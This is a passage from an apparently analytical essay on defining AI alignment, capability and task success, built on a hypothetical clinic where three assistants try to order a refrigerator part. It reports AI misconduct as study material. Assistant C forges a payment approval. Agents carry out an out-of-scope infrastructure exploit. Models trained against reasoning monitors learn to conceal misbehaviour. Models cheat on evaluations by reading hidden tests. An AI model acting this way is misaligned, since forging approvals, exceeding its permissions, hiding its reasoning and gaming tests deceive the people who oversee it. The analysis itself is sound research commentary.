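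*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a position paper, argues that developers should set real competence as a minimum and grade it by outcomes. Developers often train models on human approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them or sound expert. The paper argues that such training rewards the appearance of competence. Christiano could accept this evidence without adding competence to his definition, because a model that has learned to please its evaluators may be trying to win approval, which is a fault in its motives.

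It is often hard to tell which kind of fault a system has. Suppose a program infers what people want from their behavior, but relies on a bad theory of human error and ends up with an entirely wrong goal. It is still trying, *de dicto*, to do what people want. Christiano's definition does not specify how wrong a system can be about what people want before it counts as having a different aim.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that scientists know too little about what goals today's systems have, if any, so in practice alignment research studies whether a system behaves as intended. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes mistakes from misalignment, which it defines as knowingly causing harm against the developers' intent. An AI system makes a mistake if it jokes about death to a user without having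 been told that the user is at a funeral. But the paper uses "knowingly" broadly, to cover harm from any cause that the system could in principle have predicted, meaning any cause present in the system or its training.

### Trying with almost no means

Christiano allows that the notion of alignment applies poorly to very simple systems. If an assistant cannot recognise a person or communicate with them, it may make no sense to ask whether it is aligned with them. Shah gives the example of a program that recognises handwritten digits, which is useful but hardly "trying" to help anyone.

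An AI system with few means can still try to do what people want. A highly capable model that can only exchange messages with its principal can still understand what the principal wants, ask questions, draft a plan, warn of a problem or propose a way round it. If trying includes using every honest means available, as Kant required of a good will, then such a model is not trying very hard if it says nothing about an obstacle.

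*ConflictBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems behave in simulated conflicts with human welfare, turns this idea into a scoring rule. A judge examines both the system's written reasoning and its actions. If the system intends to save someone and fails only because of its own cognitive limits or its environment, the judge must record an alignment success. The judge records a failure if the system plans to pretend to help, or if it writes down the key steps of a rescue and then does something unrelated. The rule also gives results some weight, because a system fails if its final action directly causes the bad outcome.

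An AI system's written reasoning can help show whether it was trying to do what people wanted. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes one of the OpenAI agents that took part in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agent noted that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but carried on because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Without that note, it might have seemed to have misunderstood its instructions. The evaluation organisation METR classed the episode as a misalignment incident. But Großmann also cites research in which training models against a monitor that reads their reasoning encouraged them to conceal misbehaviour. A sincere-looking plan is therefore weaker evidence of a model's intentions when a developer has trained the model to produce such plans.

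Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence, but a system with few means has few opportunities to take them. A could not have paid for the part from the clinic's account, so nobody knows whether it would spend the clinic's money carefully. Its lack of payment authority did test its honesty, because it could apparently have forged an approval, as C did, but chose to report the problem.

Is an untested disposition worth less, or do people only know less about it? A comment on Hubinger's post illustrates the question with a weak robot whose objective is to beat a person at chess. The robot seems aligned because it only makes good chess moves, but a stronger robot with the same objective might find a way to drug the person's tea. If "aligned" means harmless given the opportunities a system will actually have, the weak robot is aligned, and giving it more means could change that. If it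 means harmless whatever the opportunities, the weak robot was never aligned, but nobody had found out.

The same doubt applies to a system that does what its operator wants because cooperating serves its own aims. It might behave exactly like a system that shares the operator's aims until it can serve its own better in some other way.

The second reading is better for judging a disposition, because a system can have one before it has a chance to act on it. If A would spend money carefully, that tendency is as valuable before anyone gives A an account as it is afterwards. The manager has less reason to rely on it beforehand, and can reasonably start with a small spending limit without thinking any worse of A.

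AI developers can copy a model, connect the copies to a simulated bank account and watch what they do, whereas nobody could rerun the life of Nagel's emigrant to find out what he would have done in Germany. But good behaviour in a simulation may overstate good behaviour elsewhere. Großmann cites a finding that models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refuse harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. The copies may also behave differently from one another, and if half of them spend the money carefully and half do not, the model had no settled disposition.

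### The verdicts on the three assistants

The definitions agree about very little in the refrigerator case.

| Definition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment (Christiano) | Aligned | Aligned, if it was only inept | Misaligned, unless it believed the manager would approve |
| Intent alignment (Hubinger) | Aligned | Probably aligned, but not capability robust | Misaligned |
| Impact alignment (Hubinger) | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
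| Outcome alignment: the request | Not achieved | Achieved by luck | Achieved |
| Outcome alignment: the true goals | Not achieved | Achieved by luck | Doubtful |
| Google DeepMind's definition | Not misaligned | Misaligned if its carelessness harmed the hospital | Misaligned |

B is a difficult case for Christiano because carelessness can be a fault of ability or of motive. B was trying and failed if it could not tell one part number from another, but it was hardly trying if it could have checked the number in a moment and did not bother. This question does not arise under Google DeepMind's definition, because a careless habit counts on its broad sense of "knowingly", whether or not B meant any harm. However, the warehouse clerk's error came from outside B, so on a strict reading B might be at fault only for sending a bad order.

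C's case shows a weakness in the *de dicto* reading. If C believed that the manager would prefer a forged signature to a fridge full of spoiled vaccine, then it was trying to do what the manager wanted, much like the assistant who bought apples. The best reply is that C could have asked. Asking would have taken a minute and the answer mattered a great deal, so C's silence suggests that it expected a refusal. The manager could also change the verdict to suit the outcome, saying on Friday that C did what was wanted and then calling the forgery unintended when an auditor finds it. Großmann argues that people should fix the relevant intention in advance, because otherwise they can describe almost any bad result as unintended.

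Christiano's definition is enough to clear A of blame, but the manager cannot tell from it whether the next part will arrive. Outcome alignment is closer to what the manager needs to know, although one delivery is poor evidence of it. B would probably fail if the manager asked for ten more parts, because clerks seldom make such helpful mistakes. But A would also fail all ten times as long as it had no authority to pay and nobody signed its orders.

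## When a system fails, how much is due to the system and how much to its means?

A can order spare parts and lacks only the authority to pay for them. If it failed to get a part ten times in a row, its delivery record would look the same as that of an assistant that cannot read a catalogue, or one that gives up after the first supplier. A manager who only counted deliveries would wrongly conclude that A cannot order parts. To tell these cases apart, someone has to find out what each assistant can do, how much of that ability it used, and what it had to work with.

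### What it means for a model to be able to do something

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt to machine learning a philosophical account of ability that goes back at least to G. E. Moore in 1910. On that account, a person is able to do something if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. These conditions include how the evaluator words the question and how the software picks words from the model's predictions.

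The running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct answer could be luck, so he has to be right about many vases. He might also have the skill but get many wrong because the room is badly lit. Or he could be right every time without the skill, if he had memorised the labels or was only picking out the vases in better condition. Language models can also get answers right through shortcuts or memorisation. An older model called BERT did well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, but researchers traced much of its success to shortcuts, such as answering yes when the statements had enough words in common. GPT-4 had largely memorised a public set of causes and effects that researchers used to test causal reasoning.

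The condition about trying is meant to exclude successes like these. Harding and Sharadin count a language model as trying to do a task if that is the best explanation of its output, which does not require anyone to believe that the model has intentions. Their test is that the output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task and stay the same when the change is irrelevant.

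Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when the evaluator changes 23 to 24, but stay the same when the evaluator asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. Now suppose the question follows an instruction to answer 57 to any question. The model still answers 23 + 34 correctly, but it also answers 57 when the evaluator changes the numbers, so it is not trying to add. A model can also pass this test with wrong answers. If it answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, however the evaluator words the questions, it is trying to add but failing.

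To test whether a model has a capability, an evaluator asks it many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set. A refusal therefore does not count as a failure. Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to explain why clever prompts or a little further training can make a model produce hate speech again after developers have trained it on human preferences to stop. The preference training makes the model much less likely to try, but mostly leaves the ability in place.

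Discarding non-attempts can also make a model look better than it is, because a model that attempts only easy questions will succeed on nearly all of those counted. Harding and Sharadin accept that the evidence is weaker when a model tries only a narrow range of questions. Their test is also hard to apply to tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input is relevant, and it cannot distinguish two internal processes that always give the same outputs. In those cases an evaluator may have to look inside the model.

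The account is harder to apply to a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt would make it try to produce hate speech. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say it no longer has the ability. Philosophers have found the same difficulty with people who would succeed if they tried but cannot bring themselves to try. One repair is to require that the agent can succeed through some action that is actually open to it. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how open an action is by how likely the model is to take it.

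### A pianist without a piano

Philosophers distinguish a general ability, which is not tied to an occasion, from a specific ability, which is the ability to do something at a particular time and in particular circumstances. A pianist on a train with no piano has the general ability to play but lacks the specific one. Harding and Sharadin mention a batter who can hit home runs but may not be able to hit one off the next pitch, and a vase under so much bubble wrap that nobody can break it, although anyone can break vases.

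They apply the distinction to the filters that companies put between a model and its users. If a filter caught every harmful output, the model and filter together could not produce harmful text for a user, but the model would keep its general ability to produce it, which someone could use by removing the filter. Similarly, A has the general ability to order refrigerator parts, but without payment authority it did not have the specific ability to order this one on that Monday.

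The manager needs to know about both the specific ability, which determines whether the part will arrive by Friday, and the general ability, which determines whether it makes sense to replace the assistant. Confusing them can also cause problems when the specific ability is present and the general one is missing. If Kevin worked for an auctioneer who only ever showed him vases he had memorised, he would have the specific ability to detect forgeries there but not the general one. An assistant that has only ever ordered one kind of part from one supplier may be in the same position, and the clinic could not predict from its good record what will happen when the supplier closes.

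### Where the model ends

These judgements assume that we know what belongs to the model and what to its circumstances. That distinction is easy to draw for a pianist, but where to draw it for a language model is partly a matter of choice.

The core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary for how suitable it is to come next. To read and write text, the function needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and a sampling procedure, which turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Companies usually add more, such as hidden instructions before the user's first message, filters, a search tool or a system that runs the code the model writes.

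Harding and Sharadin count only the central function as the model and treat everything else, including the tokenizer, as background conditions. They regard this as a convention and justify it by what researchers do. We could sensibly treat a feature as part of the model if it stayed the same in every evaluation, but researchers vary the parts around the function. One group, for example, significantly improved results on a set of abstract puzzles by changing how the software divided the input into tokens. When the surrounding software becomes very complex, for instance by chaining many model calls, Harding and Sharadin think it is better to say that somebody has built a new model.

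Drawing the system's boundary around the model alone makes it easy for the model to count as capable, because one favourable set of background conditions is enough. Suppose a developer gives a weak model a scaffold that looks up the right part, fills in the order form and leaves the model only to confirm the order. Orders will go out correctly, though the scaffold completes nearly every step. The condition about trying excludes the crudest cases, such as a prompt that contains the answer for the model to repeat, but it does not settle how much help a model can get and still count as capable.

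A wide boundary has the opposite fault. If the "system" includes its tools, accounts and permissions, then A is incapable of ordering parts, and we can't say that it failed for lack of means. The sensible boundary depends on who is asking. A laboratory that wants to know what its training achieved should draw the boundary close to the central function. The clinic bought a model and a scaffold together, so it has little reason to separate them, but it has reason to leave its own payment account outside the boundary, because that is the part it can change quickly.

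### Averaging over every environment

Another way to keep circumstances from distorting the verdict is to average over a great many of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low, because it gets a high reward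 in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere.

On this definition, a lack of means does little to lower an agent's standing. If no action in an environment can earn any reward, every agent gets zero there, and their order does not change. A lucky result also counts for little. Legg and Hutter imagine twenty $10 notes on a table. A questioner points at each in turn and asks "Yes or No?", and the player keeps the note after answering yes. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will always say yes, but on that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. Somebody who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive by luck, which is also how B's delivery succeeded. Saying yes was still the more intelligent choice, because intelligence lies in choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what the player knows.

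The formula is less useful to a manager who wants to know why a particular order failed. Nobody can calculate it exactly, since no program can work out K for every environment. It also puts no limit on the agent's computation, so it leaves out time and computing budget, two of the means that matter most in practice. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) describes a more modest standard, by which an agent acts rationally if it makes the best decisions it can with the information and resources it has.

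The formula also does not distinguish an agent that cannot do something from one that can but does not bother, because both earn little reward. Legg and Hutter accept this, arguing that intelligence an agent never used could not be observed and would have no practical effect. But the difference would matter to a clinic, which would need to replace an assistant that cannot compare suppliers but might only need to give clearer instructions to one that stops after the first supplier.

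### Measuring effort

Kant required a good will to summon all the means in its power. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure something similar in software. They define goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as follows:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (best return at the same capability − random return)

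The return is the total reward on a task. The random return is what an agent would get by choosing actions at random, and the best return is what this particular agent would get if it made full use of its abilities. All three are averages over many attempts. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as it could, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the estimate of its abilities was too low.

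Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, with every height equally likely, so two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. If the model measures well enough to find the two tallest every time, but its towers average only 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.6, the share of the possible gain over random choice that it achieved. Another model might build towers of the same average height but measure so badly that 16.5 cm is the best average it could manage. That model scores 1, because it did as well as its measuring allowed.

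Everitt and colleagues used simulated blocks of this kind. A model could measure a block by writing a command, but the readings were noisy, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. Averaging sixteen readings of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from about 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm. To build a tall tower, a model should therefore measure each block several times.

There were four main tasks. In the first, the model built the tallest two-block tower it could. In the second, it was told the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as nearly equal as possible, which is hard when there are many blocks. The third was a longer version in which it also had to build the towers, with a one-in-five chance that an action would go wrong and a one-in-five chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear. The fourth combined all of this and did not reveal the heights.

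The best return is the difficult quantity to measure in the formula, because nobody can watch a model do its best. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by testing each skill separately. For the two-block tower, they asked a model only to measure the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added these errors to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the tower's true height. The average is what the model would have achieved if it had measured as carefully during the larger task as it did when measuring was its only job.

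They ran every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks on eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because these models often made up the environment's replies. The results date from March and April 2025, so they can't be used to judge the agents in use in late 2026.

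Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they appeared to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but did not. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, though no block could be that tall.

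The score compared each model's performance with what its skills allowed. No model did the longer building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly because they did about as well as they could. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to order when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the others on the longer task, so they scored lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer did not matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its estimated best.

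The scores depend on the assumption that a short task requires less effort than a long one. If a model is careless even when it has only one block to measure, the test will underestimate its ability and overestimate its effort. Everitt and colleagues also point out that a model may be pursuing other goals from its training, such as keeping its answers short and finishing promptly. A model that measures each block only once may be working diligently toward one of those goals.

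### When the agent has the wrong picture

An agent can also fail while making full use of its abilities if it has misunderstood its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such cases by looking inside one model, GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it text maps of square grids 7 to 15 cells wide, ranging from open grids to full mazes, and asked it to reach a goal one step at a time. It made the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest.

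They then trained a second, much smaller network to predict what was in each cell from the model's internal activity, and used its predictions to reconstruct the map the model seemed to be using. The network identified about 70% of cells correctly and usually placed the goal within two steps of its true position, but it recovered the walls poorly. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, ranging from 37.4% in full mazes to 88.4% on grids with few walls.

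If this is correct, more than half of the errors came from inaccurate beliefs about the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal. The exact share is uncertain because, with only four possible moves, some of the matches must be due to chance, and because the map is the smaller network's reconstruction of what the model believes. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity to move the goal or the agent, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they have not shown that the reconstructed map causes the moves.

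They also found mistakes that are hard to explain by a poor map. On some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves there were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. An agent with a habit like this has the ability and the means to reach the goal but is partly pursuing something else.

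### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They mainly criticize an earlier measure, under which an agent is more goal-directed the better we can predict its behavior by assuming it is pursuing a goal. In the standard example, a mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze probably wants the cheese.

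Rajcic and Søgaard consider a maze with the cheese removed. Every path is then equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves like one wandering about. They also point out that a mouse in an ordinary maze might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger, and that all of these goals predict the same path. Adding a second mouse makes the goal harder to measure, because each mouse may be acting on a guess about what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become impractical. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a chosen model fits the agent, not a property of the agent itself.

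They argue that looking inside the agent does not help, because different systems can pursue the same goal through quite different internal arrangements. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. But the experiment is weak evidence about larger agents. Arghal and colleagues read a model's activity while it worked, rather than its raw weights, and recovered the approximate position of the goal.

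The case of the missing cheese is a good objection to any measure that infers effort from results alone. Everitt and colleagues avoid most of this objection, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that comparing an agent with its own abilities could in theory deal with such cases. When nothing the agent does can make a difference, the best return equals the random return, so the formula divides by zero and the result is undefined. This is correct, because an observer can't learn anything about the agent's effort by watching it in that situation.

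Uncertainty about the agent's goal also matters less here, because Everitt and colleagues state the goal in the prompt and measure how hard the model works towards it. Their scores depend on how they describe the task and divide it into skills, but can still be informative. The eight models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in much the same order when Everitt and colleagues looked at how often a model measured a block or whether it rebuilt a fallen tower. This agreement would be surprising if the scores reflected only the way the researchers set up a task. However, all the results come from one simulated world of blocks, so the order may not hold for software engineering or buying refrigerator parts.

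### How much difference the means make

The effect of means is easier to measure than effort, because an evaluator can keep the model the same and change what it has to work with. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and much of it concerns scaffolds.

Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) collects pairs of published results in which the same model ran in two different scaffolds. The median gap was 15.6 percentage points overall, 10 points on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, and 27 points on GAIA, a test of general assistants. The largest gaps appeared where one scaffold was built for the benchmark and the other was general. The gaps are absolute differences, so ordinary variation between runs makes these figures larger.

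*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, made a more controlled comparison and found much smaller gaps. It ran two recent models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source coding scaffolds on the same 50 tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points. The gaps were probably smaller because all three scaffolds were general programming tools. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Two scaffolds with similar success rates can therefore perform differently under a token limit, because the less efficient one may run out before it finishes.

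Specialised scaffolds can also be cheaper. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found cases in which a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one for about a hundredth of the price. But the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared the two kinds on three benchmarks, using the same models, and found that the general scaffolds cost less in 20 of 24 comparisons, though the specialised ones were consistently more accurate.

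More computation does not always help either, and it counts as a means only if the system can use it. The same project tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini, at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before acting. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy.

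Some failures have nothing to do with the model's decisions. Benchmarks usually run an agent in a sealed-off section of a computer with a fixed amount of memory. Anthropic explains that if the limit is strict, a momentary rise in memory use can end an attempt that would have succeeded, and the benchmark then records a failure for the model. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's experiments, reports that the company varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, and that five times the standard memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The post adds that time limits also affect scores, and that success rates vary with the speed of the connection to the model, which depends on the time of day.

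Settings can affect a model's score even on a written test with no tools. The Decoder reports that the research organisation Epoch AI compared four popular software libraries for running benchmarks and found that they used different prompts and different amounts of randomness in choosing words. The same model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that such differences make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare.

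There is less evidence about the effect of token limits alone. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the organisation improved its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. Because it changed all three at once, the results don't show how much the extra tokens contributed. Epoch AI now leaves the older results off its main chart. This is the right decision, because a reader comparing a model tested in January with one tested in March could credit the model for a higher score that came from the improved test setup.

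### What a fair comparison holds constant

Harding and Sharadin argue that evaluators who want to compare models' capabilities should look for the conditions in which each model does best, rather than test every model in exactly the same conditions. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, so identical conditions can handicap models unequally. To exclude conditions that give the answer away, they argue, evaluators should use the requirement about trying.

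This is right in principle, but it creates a new inequality. A company that spends a month adjusting a scaffold to its own model and an afternoon adjusting one to a competitor's will find its own model more capable. The search for good conditions has to be equally thorough for both models. And a buyer may not care about either model's best conditions if it could never afford to provide them.

| Question | What to vary | What to keep the same |
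|---|---|---|
| Which model is more capable? | The model, with the scaffold and prompts that suit it | The tasks, and the effort spent on finding good conditions |
| Which product should we buy? | The model and scaffold together | The tasks, and the money and time the buyer would really provide |
| Is the model making an effort? | Whether it uses a skill alone or as part of a larger task | The model, tools and budget |
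| Would more means help? | One resource at a time | The model and everything else it has |

Many published comparisons mix the first two questions because they give each model a different scaffold and then rank the models. When two models in different scaffolds are a few points apart, there is little reason to think the higher-scoring model is better. Also reporting the cost of each solved task would at least let a buyer with a small budget choose sensibly.

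### Dividing up A's failure

A's capability is the easiest part to judge. Its order needed only a signature, and the clinic could ask A for other parts to test whether it got that far by luck. If A finds a different part for a different refrigerator, and the same part when the manager rewords the request, it also passes Harding and Sharadin's test for trying.

A's effort is harder to score. Suppose delivery by Friday counts as 1 and anything else as 0, and random actions would almost never produce the part. If nobody would ever have signed the order, then no honest course could have succeeded, the formula divides by zero, and the clinic can learn nothing about A's effort from the missing part. Suppose instead that managers sign half of the orders they receive on a Monday, so the best honest return is 0.5. An assistant that always sends the order on Monday also averages 0.5, so its score is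 1, even though half its orders fail.

This works only if we leave out forgery. The formula compares an agent with the best it could do at its level of capability, and A was apparently capable of forging an approval. If forging would always have worked, the best return is 1, so A scores 0.5 and C scores 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that many ethical principles require an agent to be less than fully goal-directed, since it is good to make money but not by fraud. To measure A's effort rather than its willingness to cheat, an evaluator has to exclude forbidden actions from the comparison or penalize them.

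A does less well if the goal is to save the vaccines, because it could have sent a message suggesting another place to store them, or reminded the manager on Tuesday and Wednesday. To the extent that either would have worked, the loss of the vaccines was partly due to A, though the failure to get the part was not.

The clinic can find out how much the payment authority mattered by giving it to both A and B in a simulation. Suppose that in 100 attempts each assistant gets hardly any parts without the authority, and that with it A gets 90 and B gets 10, because B keeps ordering the wrong ones. The authority then adds about 90 deliveries for A but only about 10 for B. Likewise, replacing B with A adds almost nothing when neither can pay and 80 deliveries when both can. Ability and means multiply each other's effects, so the manager can't attribute a fixed percentage of A's original failure to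 its means. The manager can still see that the authority adds about nine times as many deliveries for A as for B.

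## How should success at a task be specified?

If the manager says that A would get 90 parts in 100 attempts, somebody has already decided what counts as getting a part. So far the request has only been for a part by Friday, and everyone has had to guess the rest. People guess differently, and whether each of the three assistants passes depends on the guess.

### The parts of a success condition

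A full success condition has six parts. The goal state and the states to avoid describe what should and should not be true at the end. The permitted means are the methods, tools and authority the system may use. The budget limits its time, money and computing. The judge is the person or program that decides whether the system met the condition. The number of attempts determines whether one success is enough or the system has to succeed every time. The definition by Thórisson and colleagues includes goal states and failure states and allows for a budget, but it doesn't specify who checks whether the world's history contains a solution.

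Suppose the manager had written down all six. The right part must be at the clinic, and no other facility may lose a part it has paid for. The assistant may order from any supplier, but only the manager may approve a payment. It has until Friday and may spend up to $400. On Friday evening a technician will check the part, the orders and the approvals, and the assistant gets one attempt.

All three assistants fail under this condition because A got no part, B got one that the hospital had paid for, and C forged an approval. The table shows what happens if the manager forgets one of the six.

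| Part left out | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Goal state | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| States to avoid | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Permitted means | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Budget | Undecided, since someone may sign next week | Fails | Fails |
| Judge | Fails | Depends on who checks | Depends on who checks |
| Number of attempts | Depends on whether one success in several is enough | Fails | Fails |

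If the specification omits any one of the first three parts, a different assistant becomes the only success. Without a goal state, A passes because it did nothing wrong, but an assistant that did nothing would also pass. Without a named judge, the verdict on B and C depends on whether the person checking looks at the refrigerator or the paperwork.

The full condition is only a test of success at the task, so A fails it even though A had no permitted way to produce the part unless somebody signed. That may seem harsh, but how A should behave once it finds the task impossible is a separate question.

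### When a model cheats

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which the research organisation METR uses to measure AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. It doesn't measure how long the model can work on its own.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. A curve of this kind has the form

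p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

METR's procedure has most of the six parts. A program checks whether the model reached the goal, and each run has time and token limits. Language models, keyword searches and people look for runs that may have broken the rules, and several human reviewers then decide how to score them. METR gives less attention to states the model should avoid. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the measure, quotes METR's admission that very few of its tasks punish mistakes and that few require careful use of a limited resource. An agent that would lose a company's data on the way to a correct answer could therefore score well.

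In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In some runs the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

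| How METR counts detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it drops those runs) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its runs are the same in each row. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours and regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this mostly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

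A smaller example shows why the results come out in this order. Suppose C handles ten orders. It delivers four honestly, fails at two and forges approvals for the other four, which all arrive. If forgery counts as failure, C's success rate is 40%. If we exclude the orders with forged approvals, it is four out of six, or 67%. If forgery counts as success, it is 80%.

Each rule depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the cheating. Counting cheating as failure means assuming that the model would have failed, and counting it as success means assuming that it would have succeeded. The first is too harsh if the model could have done the work honestly but found a shortcut. On Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, the runs should be dropped, because a model that looks up the answer is not attempting the task. But dropping them is neutral only if the remaining runs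 are a fair sample. Sol's were not, because its cheating left no data for several of METR's most informative long tasks.

The usual rule is the best of the three for someone who wants to rely on a model's work, since a customer can't use a solution that passes the test only by cheating. It is less suitable for estimating the most a model could do. Under all three rules, any cheating that the reviewers missed counts as success. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of Sol's cheating rate may be due to the test. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

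Other models cheat much less or much more. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan measured how often models got a high score without doing the assigned task. The rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These tests differ from METR's, but if the rates are roughly right, the rule on cheating would hardly affect the first model's result and could decide the second's, so a comparison between them would depend largely on the rule.

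Measuring how long tasks take people, which the time horizon depends on, involves a similar choice. METR bases its task lengths only on people's successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. This makes sense, because a task that many experts fail is harder than the times of those who finished it suggest. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon.

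### Tests that pass bad work

Even if no model cheats, a model's work can be judged wrongly. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to judge it. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, which check that the problem is gone and that the rest of the program still works.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the software behind some of these problems reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and, as a check on their judgments, 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, meaning accepted. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix, and they decided whether they would merge it. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted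 therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

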